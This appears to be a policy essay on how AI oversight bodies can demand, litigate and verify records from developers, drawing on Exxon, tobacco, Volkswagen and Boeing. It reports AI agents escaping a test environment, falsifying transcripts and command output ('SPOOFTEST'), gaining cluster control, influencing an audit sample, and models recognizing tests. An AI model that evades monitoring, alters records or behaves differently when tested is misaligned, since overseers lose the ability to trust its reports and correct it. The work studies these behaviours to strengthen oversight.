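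Second requests are expensive even after bargaining. In a 2014 survey, the economists Peter Boberg and Andrew Dick put the typical cost of complying at about $4.3 million. It is hard to say whether the cost would be higher now, since companies keep far more messages but software can do more of the reading. The law firm Dechert, which tracks major US merger investigations, has found that they have taken around 11 or 12 months on average in recent years, though answering the request takes up only part of that time.

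Merger reviews are an imperfect model for AI oversight because merging companies want to close their deal and are hurt by delay. A developer under investigation may be willing to prolong talks about whose files to search until the public loses interest. An oversight body should therefore set a date on which the original demand takes effect again unless the two sides have agreed in writing on a narrower one. The body should get something in return for each concession, such as earlier delivery of the most important logs. Even if the developer is allowed to search fewer files, it should keep preserving everything covered by the original demand, in case the narrower search misses something.

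### A demand after agents escape

Suppose a developer starts a cybersecurity test on 23 February. On 2 March, some of the agents get out of the test environment and onto the internet. A monitoring alert fires that evening, but the test runs until 9 March, when another company reports a break-in. The oversight body serves a demand on 12 March, which begins with its reasons:

> Between 2 and 9 March, agents in the company's cybersecurity test reached computers outside the test environment, including at least one belonging to another company. The authority suspects that staff received a warning on 2 March and let the test continue. It is investigating whether the company failed to secure its models, assess their risks or report a serious incident. The records below are necessary to establish what the agents did, who knew about it, and whether the danger continues.

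A real demand would also cite the legal provisions, the penalties and the right to object. The table lists six items, each with an overbroad version.

| Question | Item and deadline | Overbroad version | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the agents still reach outside systems? | A list of every outside system and account they reached, with the test environment's network and access logs since 23 February. **48 hours** | All the company's network logs | Relevance and burden, since most of the logs record ordinary work |
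| 2. Which models and people were involved? | The inventory entry for each model version in the test, the location of its weights, and the names of everyone who approved the test or handled the alert. **48 hours** | The weights of every model the company has trained | Necessity, because a list answers the question |
| 3. What did the agents do, and why? | Complete transcripts of every agent in the test, with the messages and files they exchanged and the original timestamps. **14 days** | Every transcript from any agent | Relevance, since the stated suspicion concerns one test |
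| 4. Why did the test continue? | The alert record, and messages about the test or the alert between 2 and 9 March involving the people named under item 2, on any device they used for work. **14 days** | All communications about safety, and an explanation of why managers recklessly ignored the warning | Definiteness; the second half also demands an admission, contrary to *Orkem* |
| 5. Had this happened before? | An index of test runs since 1 September, when the company first tested this model, with the transcripts of every run that triggered an alert about outside access and of 300 others chosen at random. **60 days** | All documents about other unsafe behavior | Clear reasons, as in *HeidelbergCement*, because nobody can tell what counts as unsafe |
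| 6. Would the model do it again? | A supervised run on the developer's own machines, in a reconstruction of the test, with its code and settings. **60 days** | A copy of the model within 48 hours, with automatic fines and no chance to object | Review before punishment, as in *Patel* |

Some of the overbroad requests would survive in some courts. An American judge might well enforce a narrower demand for network logs, and *Morton Salt* would permit a good deal of inquiry into other incidents, even if it were prompted only by curiosity. But each overbroad request gives the developer a respectable reason to go to court, and the oversight body would gain little from the extra records.

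A deadline of 48 hours is short, so items 1 and 2 cover only lists and logs that the developer should already have. If the developer needs longer to identify every outside system, it can send what it has and say what is missing. The demand should also require the developer to stop deleting anything covered by the six items as soon as it receives the letter. If it objects to the deadline, a judge can then consider the objection while the records are preserved.

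Under item 3, the oversight body can ask for every transcript because the test limits the scope of the request. Item 4 covers only one week of messages involving the people named under item 2. If the oversight body later needs more messages, it should explain exactly why in its second demand.

The random sample in item 5 is meant to catch anything the monitoring may have missed. If 1% of the runs without an alert involved unauthorized access, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to about 26%, so finding none in the sample would not rule out a rare problem. The developer could reasonably object to handing over every transcript from six months of testing, but it would have trouble calling 300 excessive. If the sample includes even one escape, the body will have a strong reason to ask for more.

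Item 6 may need a separate legal basis, such as Article 92 in the EU, and the FTC may have no power to require a run. An agency in either position should put item 6 in a separate document, so that a dispute over access to the model doesn't delay the other five items.

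## Delay, privilege claims and claims of retaliation

Even a carefully drafted demand can take years to enforce. The recipient can challenge it in several courts, withhold records as confidential communications with lawyers, or argue that the agency is punishing it for its views. Exxon and the tobacco companies used such objections to delay investigators for years. But other recipients were probably right that officials were abusing their power, so courts can't dismiss these objections without considering them.

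### Exxon's challenge in Massachusetts

In 2015, journalists published internal documents suggesting that Exxon had known about climate change long before the public did. Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, suspected that the company had misled the state's consumers and investors, so she sent it a civil investigative demand for records of what it knew and when, some dating back to 1976. Exxon sued "instead of complying", according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The dates below come mainly from Climate Case Chart's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*.

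| Date | Event | Months since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2016 | Healey issues the demand | 0 |
| 15 and 16 June 2016 | Exxon challenges it in a federal court in Texas and then in a Massachusetts state court | 2 |
| 11 January 2017 | The state court orders Exxon to comply | 9 |
| 29 March 2018 | A federal court in New York, which had taken over the Texas case, dismisses it | 23 |
| 13 April 2018 | Massachusetts's highest court upholds the order to comply | 24 |
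| 7 January 2019 | The US Supreme Court declines to hear Exxon's appeal | 33 |

Exxon's best argument was that Massachusetts had no jurisdiction over it, because it was headquartered in Texas and said it had no direct contact with Massachusetts consumers. The state's highest court rejected this argument in *Exxon Mobil Corporation vs. Attorney General* (Cypher, 2018) because more than 300 filling stations in the state used Exxon's brands and the company had the right to approve their advertising. Healey had to learn what Exxon knew before she could determine whether that advertising was misleading.

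This reasoning would help a state that suspected an AI developer of exaggerating the safety of its products. Even if the developer kept its test results in California, they would still be relevant to what it had told customers elsewhere. The reasoning would help much less with an internal model that the developer had never advertised or sold.

Exxon's other objections were weaker. It complained of the burden, but it had already given New York's attorney general 1.4 million pages in response to a similar demand. It also argued that documents from 1976 were irrelevant because the consumer law had a four-year time limit. Cypher answered that an old document can still show what a company knows today. Exxon needed little effort to add these arguments to its challenge, and the state had to answer each one.

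AI developers release models much faster than these courts ruled. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about four months later. At that pace, a developer could release eight more versions in the 33 months between Healey's demand and the end of Exxon's appeals. The records might still support a penalty, but they would arrive too late to affect the release of the model they described. If the developer kept its agents' transcripts for only a year, it would also have deleted most of them by then unless someone had ordered it to preserve them.

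The state courts weren't especially slow either. Foley Hoag's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Attorney General's Exxon Investigation Can Proceed* calls that part of the dispute "mercifully compact", with only one hearing in each court. Nearly 11 months passed between the first court's order and the hearing on appeal. The dispute would probably have lasted longer if the first judge had agreed to wait for the federal case, or if the appeal had gone through the intermediate court before reaching the highest court.

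### Research sent through lawyers

Privilege exists so that people can tell a lawyer what they have done and get honest advice. A developer whose agents have broken into a hospital's server should be able to ask its lawyers whether it is liable without having to give the regulator their answer. But tobacco companies used privilege to hide scientific research, and much of it became public only after Minnesota and a health insurer sued.

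The fullest account is *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), written by three of the plaintiffs' lawyers. It is hardly neutral, but it quotes extensively from the companies' documents and the court's findings. The industry had advertised its Council for Tobacco Research as an independent scientific body, but industry lawyers chose some of its "special projects" for their usefulness in lawsuits and public relations. According to one company's document, a proposal that the council's scientific director didn't like could become a "lawyers' special project". The companies then claimed that the results were privileged.

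R.J. Reynolds also claimed privilege over more than 2,500 research reports by one of its own scientists, Frank Colby, saying he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. Colby testified that the work had mostly been "channeled through the lawyers". The plaintiffs asked him whether his analyses had really been for the entire company.

A company that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them in a privilege log. The log gives each document's date, author and recipients, with a short description, so that the other side can challenge the claim without seeing the document. The system depends on honest descriptions. R.J. Reynolds described a 1955 report in its log as confidential information to help lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue". The company handed over the report 43 years after its scientist wrote it. The report was titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking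 Studies", and Ciresi and colleagues say that it contained no legal analysis or advice.

### Opening the tobacco files

Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994. By the spring of 1997, the companies had produced more than 30 million pages but were claiming privilege over about 150,000 documents. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that even at five minutes per document, one person would need 12,500 hours, or more than six working years, to check them. He instead told the parties to sort the documents into categories. The companies refused to propose any, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list, which included scientific research, public statements about health, and documents with no sign that a lawyer had written or received them.

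Fitzpatrick appointed a special master, a neutral lawyer named Mark Gehan, to review a sample from each category. Gehan drew documents at random and told the companies which ones he had chosen, so that they could defend each claim. They promptly withdrew many of those claims. Gehan kept the documents in the sample anyway. Dropping them would have made the remaining claims look more justified than they were.

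The companies could lose a privilege claim on either of two grounds. Some documents had never been privileged, because a scientific report doesn't become legal advice when someone sends it to a lawyer. Others might have been privileged but fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection when a client uses a lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. In May 1997, Fitzpatrick found enough preliminary evidence that the companies had used lawyers to hide health risks they were publicly denying. He cautioned that he had not decided whether they had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. Gehan then let the companies rebut the evidence and applied a stricter test than most courts use, asking whether fraud was more likely than not.

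The review began with documents from Liggett, a small cigarette maker that had settled with Minnesota and given up its own privilege claims. The other companies still objected, but in December 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered the release of 834 of about 2,000 documents. He asked whether the companies had claimed privilege over so much harmless material to build a bigger "haystack" for their "needles". In February 1998, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 of the more than 230,000 documents the other companies were then withholding.

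Only about one in six of the documents withheld as privileged were released. The Minnesota Daily's *Special master rules tobacco industry documents* reports that Gehan, the special master, agreed with the companies in most categories. A regulator that treated every privilege claim as a trick would have been wrong about most of these documents. But the released documents included the research on smoking and health, which the state needed most.

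Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation on 7 March, partly as a sanction for what he called a "pattern of abuse". The companies lost in the state's court of appeals ten days later. Minnesota's highest court paused the release but then refused to intervene, and the US Supreme Court rejected the companies' request on 6 April. The courts probably moved so fast because the trial had already begun. The plaintiffs got the documents that month, and the case settled on 8 May.

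The release came 11 months after the order on categories, a third of the time Exxon spent contesting one demand. Sampling made this speed possible, but it risked releasing documents that really were privileged. Bob Weber, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, objected to taking away the privilege "without looking at the documents". His objection was reasonable for a category that mixed research and legal advice, since a ruling based on a sample can't identify the exceptions. McDermott, a critic of the tobacco rulings, argued that they had damaged privilege more generally.

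### Safety tests commissioned by lawyers

An AI developer could adapt the tobacco industry's method by having its outside lawyers commission a test of a model. The testers would report only to the lawyers, who would list the results in a privilege log as legal advice. The company could still publish the results if they were good. This is an inference from the tobacco cases, not an account of what any developer has done.

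The tobacco rulings suggest how an oversight body could respond to privilege claims. Fitzpatrick held that manufacturers had a duty to research the safety of their products, whether or not anyone was suing them. AI developers have similar duties under the laws of the EU, California and New York. A developer could hardly argue that a legally required test existed only to help its lawyers. The argument would be more plausible for an extra test that its lawyers requested after an incident.

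The body can also separate facts from legal advice. Transcripts, scores and monitoring alerts usually come from the developer's ordinary software, and copying them to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. The body should demand copies taken directly from the systems that hold them, and require a detailed privilege log for everything the developer withholds. Each entry should name the model version, the test, the people who ran it and everyone who received the results, and state whether anyone used the results in deciding to release the model. Test results that managers relied on for that decision are part of the company's business records.

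The crime-fraud exception is less likely to help, because the investigator needs evidence of fraud before seeing the documents that might prove it. Minnesota had already obtained millions of pages, and Liggett's settlement made available some of the documents the lawyers had been withholding. An AI overseer asking about a single incident may have nothing comparable.

### When the demand itself is the punishment

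A demand can harm its recipient even if no court enforces it. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. On 20 November, X sued the group and its reporter. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened a consumer-protection investigation the same day and later sent a sweeping demand for records. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), Paxton had called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and encouraged other states to investigate the group.

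Federal judge Amit Mehta blocked Paxton's demand in April 2024. He found that the investigation had made Media Matters "self-censor when making research and publication decisions", as MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters* reports, and had restricted its communications with sources. The appeals court upheld the injunction in May 2025. One of its judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, doubted that this chilling effect was enough to show harm but agreed that Paxton had harmed the group in other ways, according to Courthouse News.

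The FTC sent Media Matters its own demand that month. The agency's requests included the group's budgets, all its analyses of social-media advertising, and the data and code behind them (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In August, a federal judge blocked the demand after finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus". In October, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against lifting the injunction.

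The FTC told the court that it was investigating possible collusion among advertisers, according to Law360's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. That is a legitimate subject for a competition agency, and the FTC eventually settled with three advertising agencies. On 16 April 2026 it withdrew the demand, saying the settlement had resolved the issues. It also asked to drop its appeal, which Media Matters called an attempt to "avoid an adverse decision", the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew similar demands to two other groups that track misinformation.

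The injunctions were based on preliminary findings, without a full trial, but the FTC had kept up its demand for 11 months, and Media Matters had to spend most of that time in court. An agency can have a plausible legal theory and still choose its target for political reasons.

#### A donor list in New Jersey

Retaliation claims come from both sides of American politics. In November 2023, New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion group that runs pregnancy centers. He had already issued a consumer alert about organizations that allegedly misled women about abortion. He demanded information including the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of First Choice's donors. His office said it wanted to contact a sample of donors to find out whether they had misunderstood what the group did, according to the Citizen Tribune's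 *Supreme Court bolsters donors' free speech rights*.

First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts said it had sued too early because no state court had yet forced it to comply. A state court later granted Platkin's request to enforce the subpoena without deciding whether the subpoena was constitutional, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that First Choice could sue in federal court. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) notes that the justices compared the subpoena to Alabama's demands on the NAACP, a civil rights group, in the 1950s. Donors may stop giving once they learn that officials want their names, even if officials promise not to publish them.

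The Court decided only that First Choice could bring its case, not that the subpoena was unlawful. In *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), King & Spalding expects the ruling to give recipients more leverage when a demand affects speech or association, but says its use beyond such cases is unclear. In June, First Choice again asked the federal trial court to block the subpoena, and the request appears to be pending. The state wants its own courts to decide, and Van Driesen (2026), a deputy attorney general, wrote in a letter that further delay would let First Choice "thwart state-court review".

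#### Could this happen to AI developers?

Being able to wait for a judge is little help to a group whose donors have left or whose reporters have dropped a story, though it is the usual defense of letting agencies issue demands easily. The power is also tempting to misuse because a hostile official needs very little evidence, and no proof of wrongdoing, to impose legal costs and months of anxiety on an opponent.

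AI developers publish research and take positions on legislation, and their models answer political questions for a great many people. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could demand the company's training examples and internal messages on politics, and call this an investigation into consumer deception. The company might win in court a year later, but by then it could already have changed the chatbot's answers to avoid another demand.

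Outside evaluators may be even more exposed. A small research group that criticizes developers or the government has much in common with Media Matters, and the FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organizations. Andrew Ferguson chaired the agency both when it pursued Media Matters and when it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the risk of political misuse is real. This doesn't show that the AI demands were retaliatory, since both companies' models had broken into other organizations' systems.

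Exxon claimed political bias too, pointing to a press conference at which Healey said fossil fuel companies that had deceived people "must be" held accountable. The Massachusetts courts thought she had only explained why she was investigating. The published documents also gave her a specific reason to suspect deception, so her case was better than Paxton's. But the state's consumer law required only that she *believe* Exxon might have broken it. A judge applying that standard alone would rarely discover that an official had acted in bad faith.

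### Faster review with stronger safeguards

Slow courts hurt honest recipients of document demands as well as regulators. First Choice spent 29 months establishing that a federal court could hear its complaint. An AI law could set a timetable for both sides, with 14 days to file every objection, 30 days for a first ruling and 60 for an appeal, or about three and a half months in all. One court should hear the constitutional claims along with everything else, so that the parties don't litigate the same demand twice.

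The drawback is that judges would have less time for difficult questions, and other cases would have to wait. A state also can't stop a recipient from taking a constitutional claim to federal court, so only Congress could require all the claims to be heard in one court. Even 104 days is too long in an emergency, so the oversight body should be able to ask for an immediate ruling on the few records it needs to find out whether a danger is continuing.

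During an appeal, the developer should hand over whatever it isn't disputing, and the judge could order it to hand over some of the disputed records too. If the developer wins, the oversight body would have to return the disputed records and could not use them as evidence. But officials can't forget what they have read, and other authorities may not keep the records secret. Soon after Fitzpatrick's order on the Liggett documents, a congressman's subpoena forced the companies to give him the same documents, and he put most of them on the internet. The judge's order should therefore exclude anything whose disclosure is itself the alleged harm, such as the names of donors or confidential sources.

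Neutral reviewers could handle privilege claims as Gehan did, with an engineer to help them tell test results from legal opinions. Suppose a developer withholds 10,000 documents in one category. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 833 hours, while reading 200 at random would take 17. If 180 of the 200 aren't privileged, about 9,000 of the 10,000 probably aren't, but releasing the whole category would expose roughly 1,000 privileged documents. The developer should therefore have two weeks to justify under oath each document it still wants to withhold, and should pay for the review of these claims if most of them fail. This would add some delay and expense, but it would answer much of Weber's objection.

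The demand's stated purpose may not explain why officials chose a particular recipient. Before sending the demand, officials should record what evidence led them to that recipient, who first suggested the investigation and why similar companies didn't receive the same demand. A judge could compare this record with officials' earlier public statements, and read in private any part that would identify a whistleblower. Officials could still lie, but inventing a convincing reason is harder before they know what the recipient will argue.

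Limiting political direction without making the agency unaccountable is harder. Requiring a commissioner to sign each FTC demand gives little protection if the commissioners themselves want to punish someone. A better rule would let elected officials set general priorities, leave career staff to choose who receives demands, and require the agency to record any contact from politicians about a particular company. But voters would then have less control over the staff, who may have prejudices of their own.

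The law can also give officials less choice about when to demand records and from whom. Routine demands could go to every developer above a certain size, on the same terms, and a demand for incident records could follow automatically when a model reaches an outside system. Companies that had done nothing wrong would have to answer the routine demands, and the agency would have to read their replies. Officials would still need discretion for unanticipated problems, and the written record and quick access to a judge matter most in those cases.

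## Checking that a production is complete and genuine

Once a court has dealt with the recipient's objections and the oversight body has received the production, it has to decide whether the production is complete and genuine. Some records may be missing, and the rest may be misleading without them. At worst, someone may have staged the evidence. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars for years, and the regulators who approved its applications didn't notice.

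### Volkswagen's test mode

To sell cars in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA for each model year. The application must include the results of standard laboratory tests, and describe and justify every device that changes how the emission controls work. An honest application would have revealed Volkswagen's cheating. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department that its applications instead came with a signed statement that it had tested all the vehicles "in accordance with good engineering practice".

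Around 2006, the company's engineers realized they couldn't build a diesel engine that would meet new US limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. In the standard test, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, so the engineers wrote software that recognized the sequence. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

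By 2012 some cars were breaking down, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. Two supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem. The engineers then made the software better at detecting a test by having it check the steering wheel, which doesn't turn when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators that this update was meant to improve the cars. By demanding documents, regulators might still have found a 2006 email in which an engineer called an earlier version of the software "pure" cycle-beating, but they had no reason yet to look for it.

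Their reason came from researchers at West Virginia University, who measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental group. In March 2014 the researchers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which certifies cars for sale in the state, tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. For over 18 months, Volkswagen employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

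The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Volkswagen's supervisors still approved a script that would hide the software from CARB at a meeting on 19 August 2015, but an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory. The company admitted the cheating on 3 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that the university's research raised the alarm and that Volkswagen confessed after the agencies had demanded an explanation. The employee's honesty also mattered, and nobody can tell how much longer the company would have hidden the software without it.

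The threat failed when CARB used it without a measurement. In January 2015, CARB refused to approve the larger diesel cars made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi's staff denied it in a March presentation, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The cars also had cheating software. The scheme eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

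A week after the Volkswagen emissions scandal became public, EPA (2015) warned carmakers that it might test any vehicle under normal driving conditions, in addition to the standard tests. CARB also announced enhanced tests for diesel cars. An AI overseer needs the same freedom. It should read the developer's results but also run the model itself, on tasks the developer doesn't know in advance.

### Boeing's missing messages

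In November 2016, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 Max, messaged a colleague that a flight-control system called MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator. He had just learned that it operated at low speeds, which wasn't how he had described it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He wrote, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Two 737 Max planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and preliminary investigations implicated MCAS.

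Boeing gave the messages to criminal prosecutors in February 2019. The FAA's parent department received them only in October, according to an unnamed source in Anchorage Daily News' *Explosive text messages reveal Boeing knew of MCAS aggression in 2016* (2019). The FAA's head immediately demanded an explanation for the delay, Koenig (2019) reports in *FAA demands Boeing explain why it didn’t disclose troubling messages*. In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had found more messages, but it didn't at first hand them over or describe their contents, Fortune (2019) reports.

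Prosecutors therefore had the first set before the second crash, but the FAA, which could ground the planes, did not. The messages alone might not have persuaded the FAA to act. Other Boeing employees had already told different FAA staff that MCAS had a wider role, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). But the FAA should have been able to judge the messages for itself.

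According to the same unnamed source, Boeing delayed because the criminal investigation presumably covered its dealings with the FAA. That is a fair concern, since FAA staff might have been witnesses. But Boeing eventually sent the messages to the chief lawyer of the FAA's parent department, and it could have done so in February.

Congress had the same trouble when it investigated the crashes. CFJC Today's *Messages from former Boeing test pilot reveal Max concerns* reports that the chair of the House committee complained that Boeing had sent it hundreds of thousands of pages "but not this one". The committee eventually obtained about 600,000 pages. It also set up a whistleblower channel and conducted dozens of interviews, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

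An oversight body can guard against this by seeking the same record from two sources. It should require the developer to list everything it has given to other authorities or to opponents in lawsuits about the same events. The body can then ask for anything on the list that it has not received. It should also ask the developer to agree in advance that the authorities can share what they receive. Boeing accepted such a term in its 2021 agreement with prosecutors, along with a duty to log anything it withheld on legal grounds. Prosecutors may still have to keep some material secret, but the overseer would know that it existed.

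A second source can also help explain a message. Forkner's lawyer argued that the simulator hadn't been working properly and that Forkner had thought the plane was safe. Boeing admitted in the 2021 agreement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. But in March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of deceiving the agency, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Union College. Before relying on a message like his, an investigator should get the simulator's records and hear from the person who wrote it.

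### Checking one record against another

The person who signs the sworn certificate of completeness may not know what is missing. Part of Volkswagen's statement to the EPA was made only to the best of the company's "information and belief", a phrase that lets someone who doesn't know about a gap sign honestly. An AI overseer should ask for a separate certificate from the person who runs each system. Each certificate should list the places searched, the method used, any known deletions, and who else has copies. If the list omits a server the company used, the overseer can prove the certificate is wrong without proving what its signer believed.

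An easy way to find an omission is to compare the production with records that the company keeps for other reasons. Suppose a developer produces results from 46 evaluation runs that used a total of 310,000 processor-hours, but the cloud company's invoices for the same project and month show 400,000. The other 90,000 hours might belong to failed runs or to another team's work, but the developer now has to account for them. Gaps in the numbering of runs can also reveal omissions, with less work. Invoices don't include the results of a missing run, and a developer with its own data center won't have any invoices, so the overseer would need the logs of the software that assigns processors to jobs.

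Some gaps in a production have innocent causes. In the OpenAI investigation, most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' software environments had erased the most recent entries. The investigators could estimate how much was missing by tracing messages on the agents' board back to the transcripts. An overseer can do the same with any two records of the same events, such as alerts and the replies to them.

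Records held by outsiders, such as cloud companies and evaluators, are especially useful because the developer can't edit them. For example, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts OpenAI supplied matched that account.

Outsiders can also be pressured to delete what they have. When Volkswagen's lawyers were about to order staff to preserve documents, some 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of them. At least two employees then asked people at an outside company that had helped create the software to delete its copies. An oversight body should therefore send preservation orders to the developer and its suppliers on the same day. Volkswagen later recovered many of the deleted files, so the body should also ask for backups before it accepts that something is gone. Where the law lets it make demands only of the developer,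 as Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act do, it can still ask the suppliers to help.

An in-house lawyer also told Volkswagen's staff to keep new data on USB drives and save only final versions to the company's system, and then only if necessary. A search of that system would have found a tidy but incomplete set of documents. One reason to question employees is that they know about such habits. Investigators can ask each engineer separately where the team kept its drafts, who objected to a decision, and which tests the team discussed but never wrote up. Volkswagen's engineers had objected to the software in 2006 and again several years later, so some of them were worth questioning long before one spoke up.

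#### What a fingerprint proves

Before a supervised test, inspectors can check that the loaded model's cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals any later change to a file, matches the one in the developer's inventory. This makes it harder for the developer to substitute a safer model. Calculating the fingerprint for Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights takes about 13 minutes, at an assumed 2 gigabytes a second. The developer should send the oversight body each fingerprint when it creates the file, because one calculated after an investigation begins can't show whether the file was changed before then.

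A fingerprint can't prove that a record was accurate when it was made. Some of OpenAI's agents had replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could list one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately. To catch this, the developer needs a separate log of what each machine did, stored where the agents can't reach it.

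The timing of OpenAI's copy of the message board raised a similar doubt. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator-level control of the cluster that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

Timestamps need checking too. OpenAI didn't have time to supply the time of every action in the transcripts, but it retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The investigators used these to test their own reconstruction. An overseer could likewise choose a few dozen events at random and ask for the original system records of each.

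### Sampling what the company left out

Comparing records reveals omissions that leave a trace elsewhere, but to find out whether a developer has wrongly withheld records as irrelevant, somebody has to read some of them. Suppose a developer hands over 1,600 relevant records and withholds 200,000 as irrelevant. The oversight body reads a random sample of 1,500 withheld records and finds that 3 are relevant.

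Three in 1,500 is 0.2%, which suggests that the developer missed about 400 relevant records. The body has received 1,600, so there would be about 2,000 in all. Recall, the share of relevant records that the body received, would be about 80%.

That estimate is rough because it depends on only three records. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 80 to 1,170, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. The table shows the estimates that other samples from the same 200,000 records would give.

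| Withheld records sampled | Relevant records found | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 400 | 80% | 58% to 95% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 2,000 | 44% | 33% to 59% |
| 15,000 | 30 | 400 | 80% | 74% to 86% |

Even if a sample contains no relevant records, several hundred could still be missing from the production. At 50 records an hour, a reviewer could read 1,500 in about 30 hours and 15,000 in 300. It makes sense to start with the smaller sample and draw more only if the result is worrying or too uncertain to act on. If 15 of the first 1,500 are relevant, the developer should redo its search without waiting for a more exact figure.

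The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognize every relevant record. If they overlook half, the sample really contained about six, and estimated recall falls to 67%. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, so the oversight body should choose the records itself. Wijk and colleagues had to make a similar check on about 20 million entries copied from the agents' message store. They treated the 1.2 million that began with "zz", a prefix the agents used, as messages. They examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found no sign of deliberate communication. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, selected at least one of the random samples they used to characterize those entries.

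Many of the withheld records will be private or irrelevant to the case, so the developer can let a neutral reviewer read the sample on its premises. The oversight body would then receive only the relevant records. The developer must keep the withheld collection intact until the check is finished.

High recall doesn't guarantee that a production includes the most important record. A production of 600,000 pages that lacked only Forkner's messages would have almost 100% recall. Sampling also can't detect records that the company never collected or had already deleted. For those, the overseer has to look for references to missing documents, such as a reply to a message that wasn't produced.

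#### Catching falsified transcripts

Random sampling is more efficient at finding widespread tampering. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained commands that agents had falsified. If an oversight body drew 42 transcripts at random from a set like this, the chance that all were unaltered would be 0.93^42, or about 5%. It would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified transcript, provided its check always spotted the falsification.

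A check that spotted only half of the falsified transcripts would need 85 for the same chance. The investigators' own automated search found 96 transcripts with falsified commands but missed others, including one from the agent that had started the message board.

The same method would rarely catch a developer that had altered a single damaging transcript. A random sample of 42 from a set of 1,300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. The overseer should therefore check every transcript from the hours around an alert or a break-in, when a developer would have the most to hide, and use random samples for the rest.

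### When a model recognizes a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize the emissions test. A language model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, from unrealistic details in the task or from text about the benchmark in its training data. The developer would then have no incriminating email to hand over, and could honestly certify test results that misrepresented how the model behaves in use.

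The OpenAI incident shows how far models can go in reasoning about a test. The agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, an idea they got from the paper describing their benchmark, ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their set showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

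This is only partial evidence for the problem overseers fear most, a model that behaves well in official tests and badly elsewhere, because these agents misbehaved during a test. But they changed the evidence to suit the examiner they imagined, and a model that expected a government inspector might do the same. Goyal and colleagues mention that models are becoming "eval-aware" as a reason to study manipulated audits, although their own experiment simulated a dishonest developer rather than a model that recognized the audit.

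The best response is the AI equivalent of a road test. Inspectors can take real tasks from the logs of a model's internal use, remove private details, have the model redo the tasks in a copy of its normal working environment, and compare the results with the official evaluation. Suppose a model disables its monitoring in 1 of 500 official test tasks and 15 of 500 tasks from real use. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 2,000 comparisons.

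The gap could also arise because the real tasks were longer or harder. Inspectors should therefore run some tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and change nothing else. If the model behaves better when the signs are there, the official results are probably too favorable. If it behaves equally well both times, the official results may still be too favorable, because the model may have suspected a test in both versions. Transcripts of work the model did before anyone planned an inspection are harder to stage, so they are the closest equivalent to the measurements made on the road.

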